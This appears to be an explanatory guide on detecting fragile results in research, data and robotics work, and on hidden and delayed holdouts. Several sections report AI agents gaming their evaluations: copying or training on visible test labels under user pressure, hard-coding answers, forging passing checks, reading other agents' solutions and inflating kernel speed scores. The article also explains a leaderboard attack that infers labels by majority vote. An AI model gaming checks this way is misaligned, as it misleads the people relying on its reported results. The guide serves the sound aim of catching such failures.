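# How to detect fragile results in research, data work and physical tasks

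## Fragile results and what a check at the deadline cannot see

People who commission technical work usually inspect it once, when the worker hands it in. The worker may be a person, a team or an AI agent, and the inspection may be a score on a test set, a script that checks a file's format, or a camera image of an object in its place. Some results pass and then fail soon afterwards, when someone runs the code on another computer, collects new data or lets go of the object. This problem is old in statistics and laboratory science, and automation has made it worse. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of developments through June 2026, found that AI systems produce research outputs faster than anyone can verify them.

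Three invented cases show the pattern.

A data scientist trains a model to predict which customers will cancel a subscription. The evaluation file, which includes the answers, is in the same folder as the training data, and the training script reads every file in that folder. The model scores 99% on the evaluation file but only 80% on the next month's customers.

A technician delivers a table of river depths in feet, but the documentation gives the unit as metres. A format check misses the error because it tests only whether every column is present, the depth column contains nothing but numbers and no row is empty.

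A robot arm sets a cup on the rim of a saucer. A camera photographs the cup upright while the gripper is still touching the handle. When the gripper withdraws, the cup tips over.

Each of these is a *fragile completion*, a result that meets its success criterion when inspected but fails when it is re-run, applied to new data, left for a while, disturbed or put to use. A plain failure is easier to deal with because the inspection exposes it. If the model had scored 60% against a target of 90%, nobody would have accepted it.

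A fragile result can come from deceit or from an honest mistake. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes AI agents that wrote placeholder solutions, simulated a finished run or forged a passing check. The data scientist above deceived no one; a script read one file too many. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, list coding mistakes, transcription errors and faulty record keeping among the causes of irreproducible findings, and call many of them unintentional. The definition of a fragile result therefore doesn't depend on the worker's motives, and an inspector can reject one without accusing anyone. Motive does affect how well a check works, because a dishonest worker, unlike a careless one, adapts to it. A check that exposes careless errors may still miss forged results.

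### Why a single inspection rewards fragile work

A *deadline check* inspects the result once, when the worker hands it in. A worker can earn full marks by building something that will keep meeting the required condition, or by making sure only that it does so at handover. Propping up a cup for a photograph takes less care than balancing it, so a worker whose pay depends on the photograph will tend to prop it up.

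Selecting the best score can inflate a result even when no one intends it. Suppose a worker trains 20 models, each of which would be right on 80% of future cases, and scores them on the same 200 examples. The scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points. If the models' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will on average score about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. The worker therefore hands in a model with a score of roughly 85% and a true accuracy of 80%.

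The score is fixed at T, so work that only matters after T doesn't raise it. In *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user pressed coding agents to raise a *public score*, which is a score on data whose labels the agents can see. In a small trial, that score reached 100% in all ten runs while accuracy on hidden data stayed near 81%. In the larger benchmark that followed, many GPT agents stopped soon after reaching a perfect public score.

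*ManipScope* (2026), a benchmark of robot manipulation, has a similar problem. Its evaluator records success when the task condition first becomes true. The rule for placing objects is stricter than the photograph in the cup case, because the gripper must have let go and the object must be almost still. But the evaluator still records a success if a cup topples a second later.

A single inspection misses more in some tasks than in others. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) rechecked 1,520 first completions of tasks by AI agents in changing environments at two later checkpoints. Of these, 156 (about 10%) were no longer complete at one or both.

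### Seven kinds of cosmetic success, and an eighth problem

*Cosmetic success* means satisfying a check without doing what the check is meant to verify. It need not be deliberate. Seven kinds are relevant here, and one result can show several at once.

- *Fitted to the scored sample.* The worker tunes or selects until the result matches accidents of the particular examples behind the score, as with the best of 20 models. When Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, gave AI research agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the score was more than 10% better than on held-back data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.
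- *Leaked answers.* The labels, or something that stands in for them, reach the worker. Fitting needs nothing more than repeated scores, whereas a leak gives away the answers themselves. In just over half of the rounds that Chen and colleagues classed as exploitative, the agent copied the evaluation labels; in nearly as many it trained on them.
- *Does not run elsewhere.* The work depends on a file, a setting or a library version that exists on the worker's machine and is missing from the delivery. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, audited 75 papers by five automated research systems, and five of one system's 15 programs called helper files that the system had not delivered with them.
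- *Reported number not produced by the delivered work.* The code runs, but the figure in the report came from somewhere else. One paper in the same audit gives a score of 25.39. The program delivered with it scores 22.79, and the higher figure belongs to a side experiment.
- *True only under one analysis or sample.* The number does follow from the data, yet another defensible analysis, or another group of participants, yields a different answer. SCORE, a large American programme that tested published social-science claims, replicated 49% of 164 papers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).
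- *Temporary physical state.* The object is in the right place only for now, or only while something holds it. Wang (2026), in *Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory*, reports that a simulated robot passed a cube from one arm to the other in 79.5% of attempts by the benchmark's own rule, and in 69.1% if the hold had to last. Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeManip*, write the missing condition into their safety rules: every released object must eventually settle.
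- *Well-formed but wrong data.* The columns, types and row counts are correct and the contents are false. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, planted faults of this kind in tables of physical measurements. In one, a mean atomic radius read 1.6 in a column of picometres; the value was right in ångströms, a unit a hundred times larger. A program in the audit by Meng and colleagues moved values from column to column within each row. That raised its score and left a table whose columns no longer meant anything.

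The eighth problem is a sound result that answers the wrong question. A hospital wants to know which patients need a bed, and the analyst delivers a model of which patients doctors admitted in the past. The model may run anywhere, predict next year's admissions accurately and survive every reanalysis. Checks for fragility will pass it because they don't test whether the success criterion is the right one. Kong and colleagues describe a related problem in research code, which can run without error while implementing the wrong algorithm. Sometimes the person who commissioned the work never settled the question. Dong looked at 57 faulty programs that three families of AI reviewers had all failed to flag, and two AI raters judged that the written task left the required behaviour open in 44 of them. To catch this kind of problem, someone has to compare the criterion with the purpose of the work,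 preferably before the work starts.

### What the other checks change

Every check that goes beyond the deadline alters some condition of the original inspection.

The usual way to check predictions for fragility is to test them on different data. A *hidden holdout* is test data whose labels the worker never sees, and an outside party scores the predictions. A *delayed holdout* is test data that does not exist yet when the worker hands in the result, such as next month's cancellations, so no one can leak it or tune to it beforehand. Either would have shown that the subscription model was fragile.

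Tests of physical work vary time or force. A *settling test* checks that a state still holds after a set time without further help. A *disturbance test* checks that the state survives a defined push, shake or change of conditions. The cup on the saucer fails a two-second settling test. A cup standing squarely on a table passes but might still fall if someone bumps the table.

A *downstream check* tests data by how well a later task works with them. The river table passed its format check, but a flood model that treats feet as metres will overstate every depth more than threefold, and its forecasts will not match recorded floods.

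Research findings need several checks whose names are easy to confuse. For example, a study of 800 pupils might report that a reading app raised test scores by 4 points.

| Check | Code or analysis | Data | In the reading-app study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-execution | The delivered code | The same | Someone runs the delivered script on the 800 records in a clean environment |
| Re-implementation | New code, written from a description of the method | The same | A second programmer reads the method section, writes the analysis afresh and runs it on the 800 records |
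| Analytic robustness | Other reasonable analyses | The same | Analysts adjust for age, or treat absent pupils differently, and see whether the effect remains |
| Replication | The original analysis or a close equivalent | New | Another team tries the app with pupils at other schools |

*Re-execution* means running the delivered code again on the same data in a clean environment. *Re-implementation* means writing new code from a description of the method and running it on the same data. *Replication* means testing the same claim on new data. A finding has *analytic robustness* if it holds under other reasonable analyses of the same data.

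The outcomes can differ. Suppose the original script drops every pupil who missed the second test, and the paper doesn't mention it. Re-execution returns exactly 4 points because it repeats the script's choices and mistakes. The second programmer keeps all the pupils the data allow and gets 1 point. A replication could support the original result or contradict it, depending on whether the app works. Re-execution is therefore good at finding missing files and misreported numbers, but nearly useless for finding errors in the code itself.

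Papers define reproducibility and related terms differently, which makes figures from different fields hard to compare. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) uses "reproducibility" only for the same analysis of the same data, "robustness" for alternative analyses of those data and "replicability" for independent data, and warns that success on one does not imply success on another. Miske and colleagues count cases in which analysts had to write new code from the paper's description as reproducibility, while *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) classes re-implementation as "robust". *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) does not distinguish reproducibility from replication, but it does make the distinction that matters most in practice. Using the same code on the same data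 supports a hypothesis for that code and those data, whereas using new code on different data supports it independently of the original code and data.

### How to judge a check

A check can miss a fragile result or reject a sound one (a *false failure*). Its *sensitivity* is the share of fragile results it catches, and its *specificity* is the share of sound results it passes. Neither share means much alone, because a check that rejects everything has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero.

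Bertran and colleagues tested a form of re-implementation in which a fresh AI agent rebuilds a model from a very short description. It separated overfitted from honest results with 100% sensitivity and 91% specificity, but its usefulness also depends on how common fragile results are. If 40 of 100 results were fragile, the check would catch all 40 and wrongly reject about five of the other 60. If only 10 of 1,000 were fragile, it would catch all 10 but wrongly reject about 89 sound ones. About nine in ten rejections would then be wrong, and someone would have to investigate each one.

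Sensitivity is also easy to raise if more false alarms are acceptable. Dong had an AI auditor read programs that had passed their visible tests. One reading caught 10.7% of the faulty programs and eight readings caught 30.0%, but the eight readings also flagged 16.0% of the correct ones. Specificity is hard to measure because it requires a set of results known to be sound. In a companion experiment, the auditor flagged 12 of 74 supposedly clean research reports, and eight of those flags identified real defects that the experimenter had introduced by accident.

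False failures have different causes in different checks. A time limit can cut off slow but correct work. Wang's robot completed 74.6% of its handovers within 8 seconds and 76.4% within 24, so the shorter limit fails some handovers that would have succeeded with more time. Meng and colleagues left one of their five tasks out of the re-execution check because its score includes running time, which differs between machines whether or not the code is sound. For replications, van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026) conclude in *Evaluation of replication success* that one original study and one replication of typical size often provide too little information to settle whether the replication succeeded.

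These checks also require money, time and withheld data. Chen and colleagues divided the 1,000 examples of their small trial into 600 for training, 200 for the public score and 200 for the hidden one. The model cannot learn from the hidden examples, and with only 200 of them the score still has the 2.8-point uncertainty worked out above. A delayed holdout requires waiting, and replication requires a new study.

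The worker is partly responsible for making a result checkable, and must hand over enough material for anyone to check it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) found that 83% of 24 automated research systems came with released code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Missing material limits what an inspector can detect. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), AI auditors who had only the finished paper did little better than chance at spotting flawed research, but did much better once they had the logs and code.

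A check's reliability also depends on how independent it is of the worker. That independence depends partly on who judges the work, and the auditing system that Dong studied will not run if the same company is declared as the vendor of both the worker model and the auditor model. The source of the evidence matters at least as much. One of the system's automatic checks traces each reported number back to its source file. It flagged all 49 reports that did not match their own files, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong number appeared in the log, the results file and the report. Comparing files that the worker wrote cannot reveal an error that they all share. Re-execution produces a number from outside those files, and in the same experiment it missed only four faults, all of them small changes to values near zero.

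## Scoring on hidden test data

A hidden holdout gives a score that doesn't depend on anything the worker wrote. Copied answers don't help on such a test, and the score of a model that looked good by luck will usually drop towards its true accuracy.

### How to set one up

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Meta in which several AI agents write and improve machine-learning programs in parallel. Before the agents start, the system splits the labelled examples at random. The agents get 80% for training, and the system uses another 10% to score programs during the search and the last 10% to choose the winner at the end. Every program in every repeat run uses the same split. If each agent picked its own test examples, one program could beat another simply because its examples were easier.

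Deleting the label column is not enough to hide the labels. When an AIRA2 agent submits a program, a coordinator runs it in a separate container (an isolated computing environment) and returns only the score. The agent never reports its own result and cannot change the code that computes it. Error messages can also reveal the labels. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, gave two coding agents a scoring script that printed the correct answer next to each mistake, and one of them copied those answers into its programs.

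The same project shows that leaks can happen in several ways. One agent used a shared version-control database to read another agent's unfinished solution. In two other runs, an agent saved advice for "future runs" in its own long-term memory. Nobody had forbidden either action. The researchers discarded the affected runs and started every later run in a fresh copy of the project, with no shared history and no test data on the disk.

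The final precaution is to keep the data that guide the search apart from the data used for the final score. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) shows its agents only validation scores during 100 rounds of experiments. The benchmark software then tests the program with the best validation score once, on data that no agent has had feedback from.

A hidden set stops being independent as soon as its scores influence the next attempt. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that repeatedly rewrites the code of an AI research agent. A rewritten agent sees only a public score while it works on a task, and the system uses a hidden score to decide whether to keep the rewrite. But the program that proposes rewrites reads those hidden scores, and across 99 proposals it could learn to tailor its rewrites to them. Srikanth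 and colleagues therefore tested two of the surviving agents on four benchmarks that had not been used in the selection.

### When the labels are in the folder

The small trial by Chen and colleagues used a simple task with census data. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each had five runs of up to ten rounds, and the simulated user asked for a better score after each round. GPT-5.4 began using the evaluation labels after 1.4 rounds on average and Claude after 3.6. Every public score reached 100% while hidden accuracy stayed near 81%, so someone watching only the public score would have seen steady progress.

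Their larger benchmark, AgentPressureBench, has 34 tasks covering tables, text and images, built mostly from machine-learning competitions on the website Kaggle. Thirteen agents attempted each task three times, with up to 30 rounds per attempt, for a total of 1,326 runs. In 403 of them (30%), the agent exploited the public labels at least once. Every task had at least one such run. The paper's conclusion gives 462 runs, but the abstract and results section both give 403, which also fits the separate rates for each family of models.

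The two main patterns, copying the labels and training on them, varied in frequency across model families. GPT models copied the labels in 94% of their exploitative rounds. Claude models trained on the labels in 71% of theirs and showed a smaller gap between public and hidden scores. Checking for suspiciously perfect scores is therefore more likely to catch copying the labels than training on them.

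Agents that scored higher on the hidden test data tended to exploit the labels more often. Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation between the two of 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after thirty. They tested only 13 models from four families, so some of the correlation may reflect differences between developers rather than capability. Even so, the result gives no reason to expect stronger models to exploit the labels less.

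Under the default prompt, all the test runs exploited the labels. The rate fell to 75% with a reminder to treat them as held-out test data, and to 8.3% with an explicit ban on using them for training, tuning or prediction. Each wording had only 12 runs, however, so 8.3% is a single run, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 38%. A ban is easy to add and belongs in the instructions, but it can't replace hiding the labels, because the agent can ignore it.

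A hidden test score measures how well a program predicts, so it doesn't always reveal cheating. In a benchmark task on old Japanese handwriting, Claude Opus 4.6 built its submission from the public labels and scored 1.00 on the public data and 0.00 on the hidden data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also copied the public answers in a task that converts written Russian into its spoken form, but it scored 1.00 on the public data and 0.97 on the hidden data. With the ban in place, it scored 0.97 on both. The hidden score stayed the same because the program's ordinary rules worked well enough on unseen text. Finding out how the agent behaved requires reading its code, and Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.4 do this. GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority of human readers on 92% of rounds, but it missed 15 cases of exploitation and raised two false alarms, so the count of 403 is probably too low.

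### Memorised answers and lucky scores

A result can score worse on hidden data because the worker memorised the visible answers, or because an inaccurate score led the worker to keep the wrong model. These problems have overlapping but not identical remedies, and there is evidence of both in AI agents.

The memorising is clearest in the project by Askarbekuly and colleagues. Their agents had to work out which verses of the Quran a person had recited, using an error-prone machine transcript, and to reject recordings that were not recitation. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each had three runs of up to an hour on 258 recordings. The score counts errors, so lower is better, and a blank program gets 2.0. Codex averaged 0.007, roughly a tenth of Claude Code's 0.078. But each Codex program contained between 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, including answers to particular recordings, while the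 Claude Code programs contained none.

For a second study, the researchers put 151 recordings in a training set and held back 107. They also removed the correct answers from the error report, told both agents about the held-back recordings and isolated the runs from one another. After these changes, the typed-in verse numbers no longer appeared.

| Average error over three runs | Claude Code | Codex |
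|---|---|---|
| First study, visible recordings | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| Second study, training recordings | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| Second study, held-back recordings | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| Held-back recordings, without the rejection part | 0.121 | 0.085 |

A mistake on one recording is the reason the full score seems to confirm the researchers' prediction that Codex's advantage would shrink or reverse on held-back data. Only two of the 107 held-back recordings were not recitation, so a mistake on either one adds 0.5 to a run's error, and one Codex run made such a mistake. On the rest of the task, Codex did better than Claude Code, and more consistently. Its extra tuning on the training recordings gained little on new ones but did no harm. Because the second study changed four things at once, it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement in behaviour came from holding data back and how much from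 no longer printing the answers.

AIRA2 suggests that luck is the explanation. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran their system on 30 Kaggle competitions for 72 hours, with and without hidden evaluation. Without it, agents made their own validation splits and reported their own scores. The researchers measured success by percentile, based on where a submission would have ranked among the human competitors. With hidden evaluation, the system reached a percentile of 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72. Without it, the system reached 56.8 and then stopped improving, ending at 56.3.

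Those figures come from the paper's main results table and imply benefits of 15.0 and 19.7 points. The text gives 13.0 and 18.4 without explaining the difference. Each percentile has a standard error of about four points, so the discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion that the full procedure helped a lot.

Earlier researchers had seen the same kind of decline over long searches and blamed overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested that explanation by choosing the final program once with the scores that had guided the search and once with the untouched 10%. If the agents had been overfitting to the search examples, choosing by those examples should have given worse programs as the search went on. The chosen programs kept improving, and the two methods gave nearly the same result. They conclude that the earlier decline came from noise in the evaluation. A favourable split or a bug in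 an agent's scoring code gave a poor program a high score, and the agents built later programs on it. They add that true overfitting may still appear as agents get more computing time.

The comparison can't show that hiding the labels caused the improvement, because the full procedure also fixed the split, moved the scoring elsewhere and separated the search from the choice. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) came closer to testing this in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*. On 29 competitions, they let an agent make independent attempts for 12 hours and submitted the one with the best validation score. They measured the *selection gap*, which is how far the submitted attempt finished below the one that did best on the test data.

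| Setup | Submitted attempt (percentile) | Best attempt (percentile) | Selection gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each attempt makes its own validation split | 62.6 | 68.0 | 5.4 |
| Fixed split with hidden labels | 61.6 | 66.0 | 4.5 |
| All attempts start from one shared baseline program | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 |

Hidden labels barely narrowed the gap, and the confidence intervals overlap. The shared baseline narrowed it most, but mainly because the best attempt got worse; the submission did not improve. Brilliantov and colleagues hypothesize that a common validation method makes scores comparable. That can't be the whole explanation, because the hidden-label setup also gave every attempt the same split. Attempts that start from the same program are probably more alike, so choosing the wrong one does less harm.

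A likely reason AIRA2 gained so much more is that its programs build on earlier ones, so a false high score can send days of work in the wrong direction. Among independent attempts, a false high score can only spoil the final choice.

True overfitting does occur when many attempts are scored on a very small sample. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a study of how fast AI agents operate computers, a coding agent looked for a way to estimate a model's score on 107 tasks from just 32 of them. It could check its methods against six models. Over 34 candidate methods, the error on those six fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

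The gap between validation and test scores is large enough to affect decisions. For the six agents in FML-bench, the average gap ranged from 0.025 to 0.045, and the average improvement over the starting program ranged from 0.13 to 0.19 on the same scale. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) reports that internal validation scores predicted test performance with only 72.2% accuracy.

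### How many hidden examples are enough

A score on hidden data is still an estimate. For a model with accuracy *p* on *n* independent cases, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. In Chen and colleagues' small trial, 81% on 200 hidden cases has a margin of 5.4 points, so a public score of 100% was clearly inflated. The Titanic task in their benchmark, predicting who survived the shipwreck, has only 45 passengers in its hidden test set. At 80% accuracy the margin is 11.7 points, and a true accuracy of 70% or 90% would be hard to rule out.

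The table gives the margin for a model that is right 80% of the time. The last column shows how much the best score among 100 independent, equally good models would exceed their true accuracy.

| Hidden cases | 95% margin (points) | Inflation from picking the best of 100 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | ±12 | 13 |
| 200 | ±5.5 | 7 |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 | 3 |
| 5,000 | ±1.1 | 1.4 |

The inflation arises the same way as with the 20 models in the earlier example. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and with 200 cases one standard deviation is 2.8 points. Going from 20 candidates to 100 therefore adds only about two points to the inflation. Real candidates are rarely independent, and the inflation is smaller if they make mostly the same mistakes.

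Scoring the winner on a fresh set removes the inflation. The winner that scored 87% on the search examples will score about 80% on 200 others, give or take sampling error. But if the worker scores the top five models on the second set and keeps the best, the winner's score is inflated again. If all five are really right 80% of the time, that score will be about three points too high, and an unbiased final figure requires a third set. Askarbekuly and colleagues put their best program into production after comparing programs on the held-back recordings, and they acknowledge that its score there no longer counts as an independent evaluation.

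Small hidden sets also cause false failures. If the contract requires 80% accuracy on 200 hidden cases, a model with a true accuracy of 82% will fail about one time in five, and one with a true accuracy of 78% will pass more than one time in four. With 5,000 cases, both errors almost never happen.

Comparing two models takes fewer cases than these margins suggest if both are tested on the same cases. If exactly one model is right in 20 of 200 cases, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Testing them on two separate sets of 200 would raise the standard error to 4 points.

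### Using the same hidden data many times

Few organisations can afford a new hidden set for every attempt, so they let workers submit repeatedly to the same one and see a score each time. Each score reveals a little about the labels, and a determined worker can combine the scores to infer labels without building a model.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe how a participant can score well on hidden test data without learning anything about the task. The participant submits random guesses for a yes-or-no task, keeps every submission that scored at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each case. Each kept submission agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 200 hidden labels and 100 random submissions, the vote will be right on about 65% of those labels, but only half the time on any other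 data, because the guesses were random.

Kaggle usually protects its final rankings by splitting the hidden data. One part is used to score entries on a public leaderboard during the competition, and the other is used to rank them after it closes. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the attack inflated the score on the 4,000 leaderboard labels but did not improve it on the other 8,000. The final ranking is therefore safe from this attack, but the leaderboard may still mislead people who trust it during the competition.

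Their remedy, the Ladder, is a leaderboard that shows a new score only if a submission beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of one point, a participant at 81% who submits a model scoring 81.6% sees 81% again and can't tell whether the change helped, hurt or did nothing. Every visible improvement is at least one point, so a participant can see only about a hundred of them, however many models they submit.

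With *k* submissions and *n* hidden cases, the worst-case error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), while the Ladder's error stays within a bound proportional to (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). With 4,000 hidden cases, going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies the first expression by ten but raises the Ladder's bound by only 13%.

Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition through a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin. The rankings hardly changed. Because little overfitting had occurred in that competition, the replay shows that the Ladder does not harm honest participants, but not how much it helps when overfitting is common. The Ladder's protection also assumes that each participant has only one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of hidden cases needed grows in proportion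 to the number of accounts one person holds.

Bertran and colleagues tell their agent only whether each model it submits beat the best one so far. They allow at most 50 submissions and stop after seven improvements, counting the first model as an improvement. These limits make it possible to calculate how far the score on the hidden data can be from the model's true performance.

The argument goes like this. Fix the training data and any random choices the agent makes. Its behaviour then depends only on the yes-or-no answers it receives, so each possible sequence of answers leads to one particular model. By the *j*-th improvement there are at most *N* = C(49, *j* − 1) possible sequences, because the first submission always counts as an improvement and the other *j* − 1 can fall anywhere among the remaining 49. For any one model chosen without sight of the hidden data, a standard result (Hoeffding's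 inequality) limits the chance that its score is far from its true accuracy. Adding up that chance over all *N* models gives a margin that holds whichever of them the agent ends up with:

ε = √( ln(2*N*/δ) / (2*n*) )

Here δ is the risk of error allotted to each improvement. Bertran and colleagues divide a total risk of 5% equally among the seven. With 5,000 hidden cases, the first improvement has *N* = 1 and a margin of 2.4 points. By the seventh, *N* is about 14 million and the margin is 4.7 points. The margin only doubles because it depends on the logarithm of *N*, the number of possible models. The number of hidden cases matters far more. With 200, the margins are 12 and 23 points, too wide to be useful.

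The guarantee holds only if the organiser fixes both limits before the work starts, since choosing them afterwards to suit the result would invalidate the calculation. For classification tasks, a sharper inequality reduced the margins to 0.6 to 2.5 points, and Bertran and colleagues observed gaps of 0.0 to 1.9 points between the hidden scores and those on a further untouched set.

On all eight datasets, agents given one-bit feedback did as well as agents that saw full numerical scores, or slightly better. An organiser who worries about repeated use of the test data can therefore adopt one-bit feedback with little loss in performance.

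Many will not need to. The agents that saw full scores didn't overfit either; only those with direct access to the validation examples did. Bertran and colleagues also cite a review of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions that found little serious overfitting. Their explanation is that successful methods are usually short combinations of familiar choices, which leave little room to fit the peculiarities of a test set. Their prompt-and-rebuild experiment supports this. The worst case is still possible, as the majority-vote attack shows, and it becomes more relevant when an agent is under pressure to raise its score and can submit thousands of times.

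### Costs and blind spots

The most direct drawback of hiding test data is that less is left for training. AIRA2 withheld 20% of its labels from the agents and did not retrain the winning program on the full data, yet it still did well against systems that had used everything. In the experiment by Brilliantov and colleagues, withholding data lowered the percentile of the best attempt from 68.0 to 66.0, a difference within the margin of error. Withholding data is harder to justify when a dataset has only a few hundred examples, because the hidden part may be too small to give a useful score and the rest too small to train a good model.

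A hidden holdout also needs someone to run it who knows the data well enough to split them sensibly. Brilliantov and colleagues see this need for human judgement as a reason their hidden split could not work automatically in practice. If scores are noisy, runs also have to be repeated. Srikanth and colleagues warn that a single lucky hidden score can make a worse agent the starting point for all later rewrites. They repeated one comparison three times per arm and still could not tell which of two agents was better at improving others, but they found more repetitions too expensive.

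Even a well-run holdout misses some fragile results, most often small overfits. The three-point gap on the Russian text task was unmistakable because the hidden set had about 529,000 cases. With the 45 Titanic passengers, the same gap would amount to little more than one person.

A larger hidden set won't reveal a fault that runs through the whole dataset. Suppose the subscription company's records include the date of the last call from the customer-retention team, and the team calls only people who have already asked to cancel. A random split puts that column in both the training data and the hidden data. The model learns that a recent call means a cancellation, scores 95% on every hidden set and fails when the company applies it to customers who haven't asked to cancel. Wrong labels can instead make a score too low. In the recitation project, both agents flagged the same training recording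 as mislabelled, and human reviewers agreed. If that recording had been in the hidden set, a correct program would have lost marks for it.

Hidden test cases that nearly duplicate training cases can leak answers even if nobody shares the labels. If 30% of the hidden cases have a near-duplicate in the training data, a model that is right on 80% of new cases and has memorized all the duplicates will score 86%. The usual remedy is to keep all records of one patient, customer or machine on the same side of the split. Askarbekuly and colleagues split by recording, and the training recordings came from only nine learners, so the same people may well appear on both sides. If so, the held-back score would be a weaker measure of how the program handles a new voice.

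The internet text used to train a language model may also have included the test data. The one-bit guarantee then fails, because it assumes that the agent learns about the hidden labels only from the yes-or-no answers. Bertran and colleagues found no sign of such exposure in their runs, but they note that only data collected after the model's training would address the problem directly.

Finally, if the metric is wrong, scores on hidden data will be wrong in the same way. Srikanth and colleagues asked agents to speed up small GPU programs, called kernels, and scored each kernel by timing it alone. They then put the kernels into complete training runs to see how much of the speedup remained. By their measure, the original agent had raised the score without a matching real gain in 55% of 38 test combinations. The best agent from the rewriting process, which kept only rewrites that improved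 hidden scores, still did so in 32%. Timing the kernels alone on hidden inputs would not have exposed the problem, because they were faster when run alone.

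## Scoring on outcomes that arrive after the deadline

A delayed holdout would expose the subscription model that relied on calls from the retention team. The analyst has to predict next month's cancellations before the month begins, when the team has not yet called most of the people who will cancel. The call-date column that made the model look good is nearly empty at that point, so the predictions fail. A hidden holdout would not expose the problem, because the hidden data also included the call dates.

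Nobody can copy or memorise an answer that does not exist yet, but the answers to old tests become public. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on predicting the shapes of proteins from a 2024 contest whose answers are now public. The best agent averaged 56.9 out of 100 with access to databases of known sequences and structures, and 24.1 without. Even the lower score may partly reflect memorisation, since Ouyang argues in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* that language models recall structures from their training.

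A delayed test also includes whatever changes in the meantime, such as prices, customers or the weather.

### How to run one

The worker first freezes either a list of predictions or a program that will make them later, and someone else keeps a timestamped copy. A list is simpler to store and score, but a program can handle inputs that nobody has yet, as long as it still runs when they arrive.

Before the wait begins, the organiser fixes the scoring rule, the closing date and the comparison baseline. The rules also have to cover missing and disputed outcomes. A missing forecast might count as a 50% guess, and a named referee might settle disputes or cancel a question for everyone. In a contest to forecast Kenyan maize prices, *Final Weeks Data Released* (AJoel, 2026) announced after the deadline that forecasts for one week in January had not counted. An organiser who makes such a choice after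 seeing the outcomes can change who wins.

Then everyone waits, and the organiser scores the frozen work once.

### Protein and RNA structures

The longest-running example is CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a contest held every two years since 1994. Its organisers ask laboratories for molecules whose structures the laboratories are about to publish, and release only each molecule's sequence of building blocks. Teams predict the three-dimensional shape, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the measured structures. According to the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17* (2026), in 2024 more than 100 groups submitted over 120,000 models for more than 150 prediction targets. Assessors may add new measures, but where possible they also apply those from the previous round, so that any change of criteria is visible.

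In the 2026 round, teams received targets starting in late April, and the results came out at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026) reported in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes.

CASP has confirmed some claims of progress and undermined others. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that predictors missed none of the folds of single protein domains in 2024. Some researchers had claimed that deep learning had solved RNA and DNA structures. The Protein Structure Prediction Center concludes that deep-learning methods were usually no better than classical ones, and that both failed badly without a similar known structure to work from.

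CASP is only partly a delayed holdout, because a laboratory may finish measuring a structure while teams are still predicting it. The test then depends on the laboratory keeping the result secret. For 2026, the organisers planned a shorter prediction window for RNA and DNA because some of those structures can now be measured quickly.

A Kaggle contest shows how a ranking can change between the immediate and the delayed score. *Template-based RNA structure prediction advanced through a blind code competition* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest, in which more than 1,700 teams wrote programs to predict RNA structures. During the first phase, teams could see their average score on a set of hidden targets. Entries closed in May 2025, with each team putting forward two programs. In September, the organisers ran these programs on 20 targets whose sequences and structures had come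 out after entries closed. Ten of these targets were also puzzles for human experts. The baseline was Vfold, an expert team that had led the 2024 CASP round. A score above 0.45 means the overall shape is right.

| Team | Leaderboard before the deadline | Ten later puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| john | 0.671 | 0.491 |
| odat | 0.653 | 0.418 |
| Eigen | 0.615 | 0.425 |
| Vfold (human experts) | 0.461 | 0.507 |

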